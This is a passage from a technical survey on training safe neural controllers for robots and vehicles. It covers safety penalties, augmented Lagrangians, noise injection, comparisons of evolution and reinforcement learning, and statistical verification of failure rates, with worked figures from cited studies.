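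### Keeping a set of trade-offs

Another approach treats performance and safety as separate objectives instead of adding them together. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The algorithm keeps the Pareto set, which contains every controller that no other dominates. A and B both stay in the set because A performs better and B is safer. The algorithm drops a controller that scores 440 with one violation because B is better on both objectives.

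The engineer can then see how much each gain in safety reduces performance before choosing. But the set can be large, and most of it may be useless. Fleming and Purshouse describe a multi-objective search for the speed governor of a Rolls-Royce Pegasus jet engine in which only a small proportion of the set was relevant in practice. They conclude that the designer needs to steer the search with goals and priorities as it runs.

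A more basic weakness for safety is that the method treats a limit the machine must never cross as one more objective to trade off. The set will often contain fast controllers that break the limit and a safe one that does nothing, and the algorithm uses computation to improve both kinds. An engineer can discard every controller with C above zero at the end, but may then have few left to choose from.

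### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian is a penalty whose weights change during the search. Curcio and colleagues use it in SMC-ES:

h = J − Σᵢ (λᵢc̃ᵢ + (μᵢ/2)c̃ᵢ²)

c̃ᵢ = max(Cᵢ, −λᵢ/μᵢ)

The sum runs over the constraints, so tilt and speed, for example, each have their own weights. The penalty from the multiplier λ grows in proportion to the violation, and the penalty from the coefficient μ grows with the square of the violation, so large violations are penalized especially heavily.

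Hu and colleagues give a simple rule for adapting the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − ε))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose η = 2, ε = 0, μ stays at 2, and the controllers in use average three violations per trial. The multiplier starts at 0 and rises to 6 and then 12. Controller A, with its 480 points and three violations, scores 471, then 453 and then 435. B stays at 450 throughout and overtakes A after the second adjustment, without anyone having had to guess the right penalty in advance. Curcio and colleagues adjust both λ and μ, using the average performance and violation of the whole population. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) applies the same approach to very small networks.

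c̃ matters when C can be negative, meaning that the machine stayed inside the limit with room to spare. The formula then adds a bonus that grows with the margin until the margin reaches λ/μ. With λ = 12 and μ = 2, the bonus stops growing at 6 units inside the limit, where it is worth 36 points. In SMC-ES, however, C adds up only the excess over the limit, so it is never negative. As long as λ is not negative, c̃ equals C, and a controller that stays a millimetre inside the limit gets the same penalty as one that stays well clear.

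Adapting the multiplier can also fail. A violation that occurs in one scenario out of a hundred hardly changes the population average, so the multiplier rises slowly. If ε is above zero, the multiplier falls whenever violations drop below ε, so violations can increase again. According to *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, even automatic tuning of the weight does not guarantee that a controller will respect its constraints.

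### Average and worst-case scoring

All these formulas need a way to combine results from several scenarios. Suppose one controller scores 500 in 19 scenarios but drops the pole almost at once in the twentieth and scores 50. Its average is 477.5, so it beats a steady controller that scores 460 in all twenty. If the algorithm uses the lowest score instead, the steady controller wins by 460 to 50. For a machine that can hurt someone, the engineer usually wants the steady controller to win.

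Worst-case scoring makes the search harder, though. If a scenario starts the cart a centimetre from the end of its track, moving toward that end at full speed, every controller crashes. All the candidates get nearly the same low score, so the algorithm can't select the better ones. Even when every scenario is solvable, a candidate that improves in 19 of them doesn't score higher until it also improves in the worst one.

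Curcio and colleagues therefore use both methods in turn. SMC-ES first evolves a controller on average scores. If the controller fails in new scenarios, the algorithm adds them to its set and continues with smaller steps, now using each candidate's lowest performance and highest violation across the scored scenarios. These two figures may come from different scenarios. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, compromise by averaging over only the scenarios in which the current controller does worst. They also begin with initial states that a simple linear controller can handle, which reduces the risk of including impossible ones.

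Their results also show that average reward can conceal poor performance in individual scenarios. For comparison, they used reinforcement learning to train four controllers for a simulated cart-pole, and all four reached similar total rewards in training. In later tests, each one's total reward fell below 12 in at least one scenario, while the evolved controllers never fell below 445.

### Adding noise to sensors and actuators

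Simulated sensors are usually exact, and an evolved controller can come to depend on that. Suppose a controller always stops the cart one millimetre short of a limit at 0.35 metres. In a perfect simulation it never crosses the limit, but on a real cart a 1% position error is 3.5 millimetres, enough to carry it over. If the simulator adds random errors during evolution, this controller fails some trials and loses points. Noise therefore discourages thin margins even when the fitness function has no term for them.

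In SMC-ES, Curcio and colleagues disturb each sensor reading x and each command u at every step:

x′ = x(1 + w)

u′ = u + vR

where w and v are fresh random draws with a standard deviation of 1% and R is the actuator's range. The simulator clips u′ to what the actuator can deliver. With noise, the lowest total reward that they could certify for a simulated humanoid fell from 12,240 to 10,978, and for a two-legged walker from 6,482 to 4,722. The tests were noisy too, so the drop does not mean that the controllers had become worse. Evolution took more iterations, but the controllers needed fewer rounds of checking before they passed.

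The kind of noise matters as well. An error proportional to the reading is very small most of the time when a pole is well balanced, because its lean is usually close to zero. Random errors that average out to zero do not simulate a sensor that always reads two degrees too high, so an engineer who expects that fault has to simulate it separately.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo evolved controllers with and without noise (5% on sensor readings and 1% on commands), then compared them on real machines. Starting ten centimetres from its target, a real cart settled in 58 steps (about one second) with the noise-trained controller and 770 steps (about fifteen seconds) with the other. On a real quadrotor, the noise-trained controller flew more smoothly and followed its course more closely, but the other finished faster. Noise was not enough by itself, since both quadrotor controllers failed in a more detailed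 simulator after only the first stage of training.

### Experiments that changed the safety term

Most experiments that vary only the safety term use reinforcement learning. Their results are still relevant to evolution when they depend on what the score rewards rather than on how the algorithm searches.

Hao's robot arm gives the clearest result. The arm had no sensor for the two pillars, but they stayed in nearly the same places, so it could learn their positions from the penalties. It lost 0.05 points for every step and 0.2 for every step inside a pillar, which the simulator let it pass through. Hao then raised the collision penalty 25-fold in one version and 50-fold in another. A separate version kept the original collision penalty and added two more, one for coming within eight centimetres of a pillar, which grew as the arm came closer, and one for rising above the pillars. He tested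 every version, without retraining, on pillars with a radius of 5.5 centimetres instead of 3.

| Safety term | Average closest distance to a pillar | Success without collision, original pillars | Success without collision, wider pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
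| Penalty 0.2 plus the added charges | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The first three versions pass very close to the pillars because the collision penalty is zero everywhere outside a pillar, while each extra step loses points. The best path is therefore the shortest one that just misses. Raising the collision penalty punishes contact more heavily but doesn't reward keeping a greater distance. On the original pillars the four versions look about equally good, so tests under training conditions would not have revealed the difference. A further version with only the height penalty kept a distance of 8.4 millimetres, which shows that the penalty for closeness made the difference. The same reasoning applies to an evolved controller with this score, although Hao did not test one.

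The wider margin made paths about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached 93.5% of its goals, compared with 99.0% without the added penalties. The arm also could not sense how wide the pillars were, so it followed the same path past wide ones as past narrow ones.

Díez and Aznar evolved one controller with CMA-ES and another with the cross-entropy method, a simpler relative that adapts the spread of each weight separately. They then changed the collision rule without retraining either controller. When robots could recover from a collision and continue, the cross-entropy controller explored an average of 20.4 of the corridor's 22 sections, and the CMA-ES controller 19.4. When they could not, the averages were 11.5 for cross-entropy and 13.6 for CMA-ES. The cross-entropy controller moved forward more aggressively, which helped only when robots could recover from collisions. An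 engineer comparing the two would therefore choose a different controller depending on the collision rule used in the test.

A safety term that reduces violations on one machine can increase them on another. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo trained controllers with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, with and without an adaptive multiplier for the safety constraints. The multiplier cut the share of scenarios with a violation from 13.7% to 2.6% on a simulated cart-pole, but raised it from 8.6% to 47.6% on a simulated quadrotor. A different safety term, which rewarded movement towards a stable state, reduced the share on both machines, to 2.6% on the cart-pole and 5.3% on the quadrotor.

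Safety terms can also conflict with the task. Curcio and colleagues evolved walking controllers for ordinary benchmark tasks, which reward speed, and for versions with a strict speed limit. With the limit, the lowest total reward they could certify fell from 6,505 to 3,016 for a four-legged walker and from 3,763 to 1,574 for a one-legged hopper. A controller that obeys a speed limit has to give up the points for going faster, so the drop is not a sign of excessive caution.

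In older experiments, adding a penalty improved safety, but by differing amounts. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot trained with a reward for forward speed alone tilted by more than 30 degrees, and its estimated probability of violating a constraint was 0.85. A fixed penalty for tilting significantly reduced both figures. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested a range of penalty weights, and the best one lowered the share of training steps with a violation only from 82.8% to 67.0%. A separate filter that corrected unsafe commands lowered it to 0.22%.

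A safety penalty can speed up learning. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020), a robot arm that lost points for safety violations reached good performance in about 12,000 steps, compared with about 20,000 without the penalty. When a violation usually means the attempt has failed, the penalty gives the learner useful information sooner.

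### Is a good fitness function enough?

A designer could combine the best of these methods by listing every known harm, rewarding a margin, adding noise and selecting on the worst of many scenarios. Such a fitness function would make a safe controller more likely, but a controller that scored well would still need further evidence of safety, because the function constrains behaviour only in the scenarios scored and only for the harms listed.

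Scored trials can miss rare failures, whatever the fitness formula. If evolution produces 100 controllers that each violate a constraint in one scenario out of 20, about 36 of them will complete 20 random scenarios without a violation (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Penalties, rankings and multipliers can't distinguish these 36 from a safe controller, because C is zero for all of them. Worst-case scoring can't either, because even the worst of their 20 trials was safe.

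*Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* describes a power-grid controller trained with a penalty for letting an angle deviate by more than 0.1 radians. By the end of training the controller stayed within that limit, but it still violated constraints in testing. SMC-ES is built on the assumption that this will happen. When a controller satisfies every constraint in the scenarios used to score it, SMC-ES tests it on new scenarios and resumes evolution if it violates a constraint in any of them.

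Adding scenarios can't make up for a harm missing from the list. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo limit their quadrotor's position, speed, tilt, rotation and rotor thrust. These limits are sensible for a drone alone in a flight cage, but none accounts for a person standing inside it. A controller could fly the drone into that person at a permitted speed and tilt, and C would still be zero.

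## Simulation comparisons with reinforcement learning

Researchers have compared evolution and reinforcement learning on the same simulated plants since the early 1990s. Nearly all of these studies measure how well or how quickly the machine does its task, and few count safety violations. The comparisons still matter for safety because they show what kind of controller each method tends to produce.

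### Pole balancing and the first large comparisons

*Genetic Reinforcement Learning for Neurocontrol Problems* (Whitley, Dominic and colleagues, 1993) compared a genetic algorithm with the adaptive heuristic critic, an early actor-critic method, on the cart-pole. Both trained a network with 35 weights, and training stopped once a network had balanced the pole for 120,000 steps, or 40 minutes of simulated time. When trials ended once the pole leaned 12 degrees, the genetic algorithm needed a median of 3,579 trials and the critic method 4,529, a difference that was not statistically significant. The genetic algorithm succeeded in all 50 runs, but the critic method succeeded in only 33, and its median excludes the 17 failed runs.

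The gap widened when trials ended only at 74 degrees, because the pole then started most trials at an angle from which no controller could recover it. The critic method succeeded in one run out of 50. The genetic algorithm succeeded in every run but needed a median of about 18,000 trials. Whitley and colleagues suggest that a critic trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure everywhere, so its predictions don't distinguish good pushes from bad ones. The genetic algorithm only ranks networks against each other, so a network that did well from a recoverable start could still become a parent.

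Interest revived in 2017, when Salimans and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), then a leading policy gradient method. The two reached similar scores on simulated walking robots, but evolution needed up to ten times as many simulated steps on the harder tasks. Across 13 Atari games, Such and colleagues found that no method dominated. Their genetic algorithm also produced a walking controller for a simulated humanoid, but took about 15 times as long as an evolution strategy. *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) showed that a single layer of weights, in place of a multilayer network, could match the best reinforcement learning on the walking tasks. It also reported that results varied widely across hundreds of random seeds, which casts doubt on comparisons based on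 a handful of runs.

### Final performance

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compared an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, and four of its variants, using the same number of simulated steps for each. When the task stayed the same, PPO and most of its variants collected the most reward on the cart-pole and other small control tasks and converged to higher scores on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

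Evolution did better when the task kept changing. Nisioti and colleagues changed it 19 times in each run, for example by adding a constant error to the sensor readings, lengthening the pole or reversing the controls. They scored each method on how well it learned each task, minus how much it later forgot. The evolution strategy significantly beat every reinforcement learning method in 8 of 18 settings, and no reinforcement learning method did the reverse in any. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in 10 settings but always forgot more than the evolution strategy. On two tasks with reversed controls, however, the evolution strategy learned one version and never the other, which is a serious weakness.

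An earlier study, *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025), also found that evolution was often better than reinforcement learning at transferring skills to harder tasks, although results varied between evolutionary methods.

Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining*, compared PPO with an evolution strategy on three walking robots and got mixed results. PPO converged about 20 times as fast on HalfCheetah, but its rewards stayed low on the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. The evolution strategy was slow but gave similar results from run to run, and it solved every task except Walker2d.

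On some simple tasks, evolution matches or outperforms reinforcement learning. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, NEAT scored higher than PPO and soft actor-critic on the cart-pole and on landing a simulated spacecraft, with 10 million steps for each method. *Near-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments* reports that NEAT and soft actor-critic both succeeded in more than 90% of trials in the easiest setting and in 50% to 55% in the hardest. One of the NEAT networks had 50 weights, while the soft actor-critic network had more than 10,000. The experimenters chose the larger network's size in advance, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning needs a network that large.

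### Number of trials

Reinforcement learning usually learns more from each simulated step than evolution does, because it updates its network more often. In the HalfCheetah runs by Nisioti and colleagues, each method had about 24.6 million steps per task. The evolution strategy scored 512 networks per generation, running each one for three trials of 1,000 steps, so it had enough steps for 16 generations, with one update in each. PPO, the reinforcement learning method, made 768,000 small gradient updates in the same number of steps.

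Comparing methods by their number of training trials can mislead if one method stops with a worse controller. Whitley and colleagues tested their finished networks from 625 random starting states, many of which no controller could have recovered from. They then repeated the training with a stricter stopping rule that required a network to balance the pole from four random starts in a row. The genetic algorithm's median number of training trials rose from 3,579 to 5,507, but its median network recovered from 371 of the test states instead of 315, and the networks' results varied about half as much. The critic method's networks did not improve.

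### Computing time

A simulated step of reinforcement learning usually takes more computing time than a step of evolution, because the learner also has to calculate gradients. In an often-cited 2016 comparison, TRPO beat CMA-ES on 11 of 12 tasks. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out that both methods ran for the same number of steps, so TRPO used more computation. When Salimans and colleagues equalised computation instead, their evolution strategy did about as well as TRPO.

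Evolution is also easy to run in parallel on many processors. In an evolution strategy, each processor can rebuild every noise vector from a random seed, so the processors only have to exchange seeds and scores. With 1,440 processor cores, Salimans and colleagues took ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk. Martínez and colleagues mention one drawback, that every update has to wait for the slowest trial.

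Reinforcement learning has since caught up in its use of parallel simulation. Simulators on graphics processors can now run thousands of copies of a robot at once, and *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that they have greatly reduced training time. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), PPO ran 2,048 simulations in parallel and often reached strong performance in less time than two methods that need fewer steps.

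The better choice therefore depends on which resource is scarce. A detailed simulation of a chemical plant may be so slow that the number of steps determines the training time, which favours reinforcement learning. When the simulator is fast and many processors are available, it matters more that evolution needs little computation per step.

### Noise in the weights and noise in the actions

An evolution strategy varies the weights before a trial, whereas PPO varies the action afresh at every step, and this difference matters a great deal on a machine with inertia. Suppose a cart of mass m receives a random push at every step, with standard deviation F. The pushes mostly cancel out. After a time D, with steps of length Δt, the standard deviation of the cart's velocity is

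(F/m) · √(D · Δt)

If every control step pushes a one-kilogram cart left or right at random with a force of one newton, the cart's root-mean-square speed after one second, starting from rest and ignoring friction, is 0.14 metres per second at 50 steps a second and 0.045 at 500. If a changed weight adds one newton to every push in the same direction, the cart gains one metre per second at either rate. A high control frequency therefore weakens exploration through random actions but not through changed weights.

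A higher control frequency also puts more steps into each trial (a ten-second trial has 5,000 steps at 500 Hz and 500 at 50 Hz). The extra steps make a basic policy gradient estimate noisier, but they don't add noise to an evolutionary estimate. Salimans and colleagues found that their evolutionary method learned Pong about equally fast whether the network chose an action on every frame or on every fourth frame.

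PPO's critic removes much of the noise in the gradient estimates, and a designer can also reduce it by holding each command for several steps. The designer may also have to change the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than about 100 steps ahead count for little. One hundred steps last two seconds at 50 steps a second, but only 0.2 seconds at 500.

Reinforcement learning loses the advantage of step-by-step rewards if all the reward comes at the end. Evolutionary algorithms do not suffer when rewards come late, but they do when almost no candidate earns a reward, so Milano and Nolfi's claim that they do not suffer from sparse rewards is only partly true. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Every controller that never reaches the top gets the same score, so there is no basis for selecting among them. When Nisioti and colleagues kept this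 task unchanged, their evolution strategy was among the slowest methods.

### Sensitivity to the reward function

Designers often add rewards for behaviour that should help with the task, such as the bonus for staying upright in many standard walking tasks. This bonus is also a simple safety term. Milano and Nolfi removed it to see how each method depended on it.

The researchers trained controllers on Hopper, Walker2d and a harder two-legged walking task called Bipedal Hardcore. For each task they used OpenAI-ES (the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues) and three reinforcement learning methods: PPO, soft actor-critic and TD3, another actor-critic method. They tested each method with and without a reward bonus for staying upright. They ran every combination ten times and judged the best controller from each run by how far it travelled, so the bonus could not inflate the result.

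| Method | Hopper and Walker2d without the bonus | Hopper and Walker2d with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | Walks | Stands still |
| PPO | Falls after a few steps | Learns to walk |
| TD3 | Fails on Walker2d and in some Hopper runs | Does better |
| Soft actor-critic | Walks in most runs | Travels about as far on average, with less variation |

On Bipedal Hardcore, all four methods learned to walk without the bonus and travelled less far with it.

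Scoring whole trials helps explain why robots trained with OpenAI-ES stood still. Suppose a trial lasts 1,000 steps, and each step earns one point for being upright and up to one more for moving forward. A robot that stands still scores 1,000. One that walks well but falls at step 300 scores at most 600, so the search moves towards standing still.

Milano and Nolfi think PPO responded differently mainly because of its random actions. Early in training, these actions are strong enough to knock the robot over, so PPO has to find a way of walking that withstands constant disturbance. Without a reward for staying up, the robot falls before PPO finds one. The same disturbance probably makes standing still harder for PPO to exploit.

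The two methods differed in a similar way on two Atari games. OpenAI-ES moved the player to one spot and kept it there, which scored very well in Centipede and poorly in Breakout. PPO's random actions kept moving the player away from any such spot, so in Breakout PPO had to learn to intercept the ball from different positions.

Comparing the two methods under one shared reward can therefore be unfair to one of them. With the bonus, a benchmark would show that PPO can walk and evolution cannot, and without it the result would be reversed. The usual rewards come from reinforcement learning benchmarks, so keeping them unchanged may often put evolution at a disadvantage. It would be fairer to judge both methods on the same outcome measure, such as distance travelled or number of falls, and to tune each method's training reward with equal effort. The same applies to any attempt to settle Lehman's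 question about whether evolution raises different safety problems.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Milano and Nolfi tested each controller in only five trials, and PPO's networks were larger than OpenAI-ES's. But the network size did not change when they removed the bonus, and the difference between walking and standing still is too large for a few lucky trials to explain. A more serious problem is that Martínez and colleagues found almost the reverse on Hopper in another simulator, where PPO failed and evolution succeeded. The results evidently depend on the simulator and the algorithms' settings as well as the reward.

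For an engineer, the practical lesson is that a safety bonus that works with one training method may fail with the other.

### Robustness to noise and changing conditions

PPO randomly varies a controller's actions throughout training. Milano and Nolfi tested a similar approach with OpenAI-ES by adding random errors to its controllers' actions. Very small errors improved performance on Hopper and a simulated humanoid and did not reduce it on Walker2d. Errors as large as PPO's reduced performance on all three.

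PPO also coped better when conditions varied from trial to trial. In a simulated volleyball game, PPO quickly learned to play well and OpenAI-ES failed. A beginner's score in this game depends mostly on where the ball goes at the start. PPO allows for this by learning from the advantage, the difference between the actual reward and the reward its critic predicted, so a difficult serve doesn't count against the controller. OpenAI-ES uses the total score, which includes the luck of the serve.

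Milano and Nolfi found a partial remedy. OpenAI-ES tests noise vectors in mirror-image pairs, so its estimate depends on differences of the form

F(θ + σε, c₁) − F(θ − σε, c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the conditions that the two networks meet. If one network gets easier serves, the difference reflects luck as well as merit. Giving both the same serves (c₁ = c₂) removes much of the luck. This version performed significantly better than the original, although only in a modified game where the serves were already balanced between the players. An engineer evolving a quadrotor controller could do the same by flying both networks through the same gusts.

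Evolution did better in the old cart-pole tests. When Whitley and colleagues trained networks with the 12-degree limit, the median evolved network recovered from 315 of the 625 starting states, and the median critic-trained network from 196. With a 35-degree limit, the gap narrowed to 337 against 296. They also tested the best network from each method in a very difficult position, with the cart at the right end of the track, moving left, and the pole leaning far to the left. The evolved network recovered, while the critic-trained network raised the pole but drove the cart into the other end of the track. When they simplified the two networks, they found that the critic-trained one made less use of the cart's position and speed. This is a plausible cause of the crash, although the comparison covers only one network from each method.

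Nisioti and colleagues measured how well each controller did after a change of task, before any further training. The evolution strategy scored highest in 10 of 14 settings. Some of the changes resemble real faults, such as a sensor with a constant error. But in many settings the controllers had trained under the new condition earlier in the run, so the result partly reflects memory and is weaker evidence of how they would handle new faults.

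### Robustness to changes in the weights

Engineers sometimes alter a network's weights after training, for example by rounding them to fit a small processor. Nisioti and colleagues tested how much change a trained network could take. They moved each group of weights θ in a random direction ξ:

θ′ = θ + ε ‖θ‖ ξ / ‖ξ‖

One comparison measured how large a change to the weights, relative to their size, stopped half of the altered networks from solving the task. On small control and navigation tasks, networks trained with an evolution strategy tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as networks trained with PPO did, depending on how failure was defined.

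This is probably because an evolution strategy scores only noisy copies of θ, so it favours values of θ for which neighbouring networks also do well. This probably also explains the lower scores on HalfCheetah, where the best gaits need finely tuned weights.

Tolerance in this sense is a weak guide to safety. A network counted as solving its task if its score was at least halfway between those of an untrained network and the best method. On the cart-pole, that threshold is roughly 250 of 500 steps, so an altered network could pass even if it dropped the pole in every trial.

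### Hybrids of evolution and reinforcement learning

The two methods can also work together. In evolutionary reinforcement learning, which Khadka and Tumer introduced in 2018, a population of networks evolves while a separate reinforcement learner trains on the varied experience that the population gathers. The algorithm periodically replaces the weakest member of the population with a copy of the learner's network, which has improved faster. Hu and colleagues studied a system of this kind, in which a penalty applied only to the learner and evolutionary selection did not take it into account.

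In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Gavra and van Kampen (2024) of Delft University of Technology combined evolution with reinforcement learning to train neural networks to fly a simulated Cessna Citation II business jet. They call the method SERL, for safety-informed evolutionary reinforcement learning. Each network reads seven measurements and moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder to follow commanded pitch and roll angles. A population of 10 or 50 networks evolves alongside one learner trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and after every generation the learner's network replaces the weakest in the population.

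Crossover in SERL combines the parents' behaviour instead of their weights. The algorithm trains a child network to imitate, in each situation, the parent whose action the learner's critic rates higher. The parents' hidden units therefore don't need to be in the same order.

The safety-informed part is the mutation. SERL keeps a record of steps after which the aircraft came close to a stall (an angle of attack of 11 degrees or more) or rolled by 60 degrees or more. It calculates how strongly each weight affects the commands in these situations and changes the influential weights less:

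θᵢ′ = θᵢ + (σ/sᵢ) εᵢ

where sᵢ is the sensitivity of the commands to weight i. A child therefore behaves much like its parent in dangerous situations, which helps only if the parent handled them well. Gavra and van Kampen acknowledge that this discourages unsafe exploration without preventing it, and that it gives no safety guarantee. With 10 networks, the new mutation led to higher rewards than two older kinds, but that comparison did not count how often the aircraft came near a stall.

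The controllers were trained on an undamaged aircraft and then tested with six faults. The hybrid with 50 networks followed commands significantly better than TD3 alone in four cases: iced wings, a shifted centre of gravity, a restricted aileron and a restricted elevator. With the aileron restricted to one degree of movement, the hybrid's error was 45% lower than that of TD3 alone. The two did not differ significantly with a weakened elevator, and TD3 alone did slightly better with a jammed rudder.

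TD3 also gave much rougher commands, averaging about 1,500 on a measure of rapid back-and-forth movement, compared with about 5 for the hybrid's population. Gavra and van Kampen attribute this partly to the noise that TD3 adds to its actions during training. The simulated aircraft responds too slowly for the jitter to affect its path, so the reward does not discourage it. On a real aircraft, such commands could wear out the actuators.

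The comparison somewhat favours the hybrid. The version with 50 networks trained for five million steps, while TD3 trained for one million. Its results also come from the best network in the population for each fault, so some of its advantage may be due to chance. To benefit in flight, the aircraft would need a way to recognise which network suits the fault, which Gavra and van Kampen leave for future work.

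Simpler combinations have been less successful. Martínez and colleagues used evolved weights as the starting point for reinforcement learning. This sped up learning in the video game Flappy Bird but did not help PPO learn to walk, perhaps because PPO's critic still started untrained. Nisioti and colleagues tried a population of PPO learners in which the weakest copied the strongest. The learners soon became alike, and the population was no better at learning new tasks.

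### What simulated scores leave out about safety

Most of these studies report average scores over a small number of trials. Milano and Nolfi used five trials per controller, Nisioti and colleagues used ten per measurement, and Gavra and van Kampen used 30 per fault.

Tests by Whitley and colleagues show that a controller can succeed in a few trials and still fail from many other starting states. Every network they tested had balanced the pole for 40 simulated minutes from one starting state. Across 625 test states, the best evolved network recovered from 446 and the worst from only 24. The worst therefore failed from at least 422 states that the best could handle.

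Averaging over training runs hides differences between the resulting controllers. This matters because an engineer installs only one controller, and a method with a good average may sometimes produce a dangerous one. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* plots each run separately to show these differences.

The scores are also a poor measure of how much harm a failure would do. In a success rate, a rover that stops short of its goal counts the same as one that hits someone. The tracking error in the Delft study measures how closely the aircraft followed its commands, but an aircraft can follow commands closely while flying near a stall.

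Comparing the safety of two good controllers would take far more trials than these studies included. If one controller fails in 1 of 500 scenarios and the other in 1 of 1,000, there is a 91% chance that neither will fail in 30 trials each.

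## Statistical certificates from simulated trials

A controller that completes 30 random trials without a failure may still fail once in a hundred trials. With enough trials, engineers can put an upper limit on the failure rate and say how confident they are in it. The calculation doesn't use the network's weights or the plant's equations, so it works equally well for evolved, trained and hand-written controllers.

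### The sampling bound

Let p be the probability that a controller breaks its specification in a randomly drawn scenario. The specification can be a set of safety constraints, a minimum score or both. If N scenarios are drawn independently, the controller meets its specification in all of them with probability (1 − p)^N.

An engineer who wants to rule out failure rates above some limit ε needs to know how easily a bad controller could pass. For a bad controller p is greater than ε, so

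(1 − p)^N < (1 − ε)^N

The engineer then chooses N so that the right-hand side is no larger than a small number δ:

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε and δ both at 1%, the right-hand side is 458.2, so the test needs 459 trials. If the controller passes all 459, the engineer can claim with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios.

The number of trials required depends much more on the failure-rate bound ε than on the confidence level. With ε at 1%, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of trials, to 917. At 99% confidence, lowering ε from 1% to one in a million multiplies the number by about 10,000, to 4.6 million, which is a serious obstacle wherever safety standards require very low failure rates.

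The 99% confidence level means that a controller that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that 99% of the controllers that pass are good, because that share depends on how many bad ones are tested. If an engineer tested 1,000 bad controllers and one good one, as many as ten bad ones could be expected to pass along with it. This matters for evolved controllers because evolution produces many bad candidates.

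The test can also reject fairly good controllers. One that fails once in a thousand scenarios has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 459. An engineer can allow for this by accepting one failure in a longer test, which takes 662 trials for the same ε and δ, but must decide this beforehand. Somebody who plans 459 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 662 gives the controller two chances to pass, so a controller with a 1% failure rate passes about 1.6% of the time.

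Measuring the failure rate takes far more trials than showing that it is below a limit. Hoeffding's inequality shows that 26,492 trials are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, whatever the true rate is.

### Statistical model checking

Computer scientists call this general approach statistical model checking. It runs random simulations and accepts a small, stated chance of being wrong, whereas ordinary model checking examines every state a system can reach, and the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version by Gros and colleagues for neural networks. Their method treats the network as a black box that picks the actions, but it still needs an executable formal model of the task.

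Not every tool does the statistics properly. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) reports that many tools either use more samples than they need or give guarantees that do not hold, often because they calculate confidence intervals from the central limit theorem. That theorem says that the average of many trials is roughly normally distributed, and the usual interval for a failure rate is

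p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N )

where p̂ is the observed rate and z depends on the confidence. If no trial fails, p̂ is zero and so is the width of the interval. After 20 clean trials, the formula would put the failure rate at exactly zero, although many controllers that fail one time in 20 would do as well. The approximation is at its worst when failures are rare, which is the case that matters for safety.

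The bound also depends on how the tester draws the scenarios, and a skewed draw can go unnoticed. *Any-horizon uniform random sampling and enumeration of constrained scenarios* (Mancini, Melatti and Tronci, 2021) discusses the digital autopilot of the Apollo lunar module, whose jets can become unavailable for a limited time, with only a certain number out at once. Building legal fault sequences one event at a time, with a random choice among the events allowed next, is an obvious method, but it can skew the sample. If only one legal sequence starts with a fault in jet 1 and 99 start with a fault in jet 2, choosing the first event by coin toss runs that single sequence in half of all trials. Each of the other 99 comes up about half as often as it should, so a failure that occurs in one of them is easier to miss.

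Step-by-step generation can also reach a dead end, where no legal event can follow. In the case studies by Mancini and colleagues, up to 91% of the sequences built this way would have been useless. Their generator counts the legal sequences of a given length, draws a number at random and constructs the sequence with that number, so every sequence is equally likely. This equal likelihood is a modelling choice, and real jets fail in some patterns more often than in others. A failure in 1% of sequences could therefore mean a failure on far more or far fewer than 1% of flights.

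### How SMC-ES works

A test of this kind can be run after evolution ends, but SMC-ES, the method of Curcio and colleagues, runs it during evolution and uses the failures it finds.

The program first samples starting states and picks a few representative ones by clustering. An evolution strategy then improves the network on that fixed set of scenarios. Running every noisy copy of the network in every scenario would take too long once the set has grown, so each iteration uses only the scenarios with the worst scores, where an augmented Lagrangian combines reward and violation into one score. Throughout, the program records the best network that has had no violations in any scenario, along with γ, its lowest reward across the set.

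To verify the recorded network, the program lowers γ slightly to allow for minor variation, then runs the network in newly drawn scenarios. The network fails a scenario if it violates any constraint or earns a reward below the lowered γ. If the routine ends without a failure, the program returns the network with a certificate that, with 99% confidence, it fails in at most 1% of scenarios. Otherwise, the program adds a limited number of the failed scenarios to the set and resumes evolution on the enlarged set.

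This removes two weaknesses of a high fitness score, because the program checks θ itself and does so in fresh scenarios.

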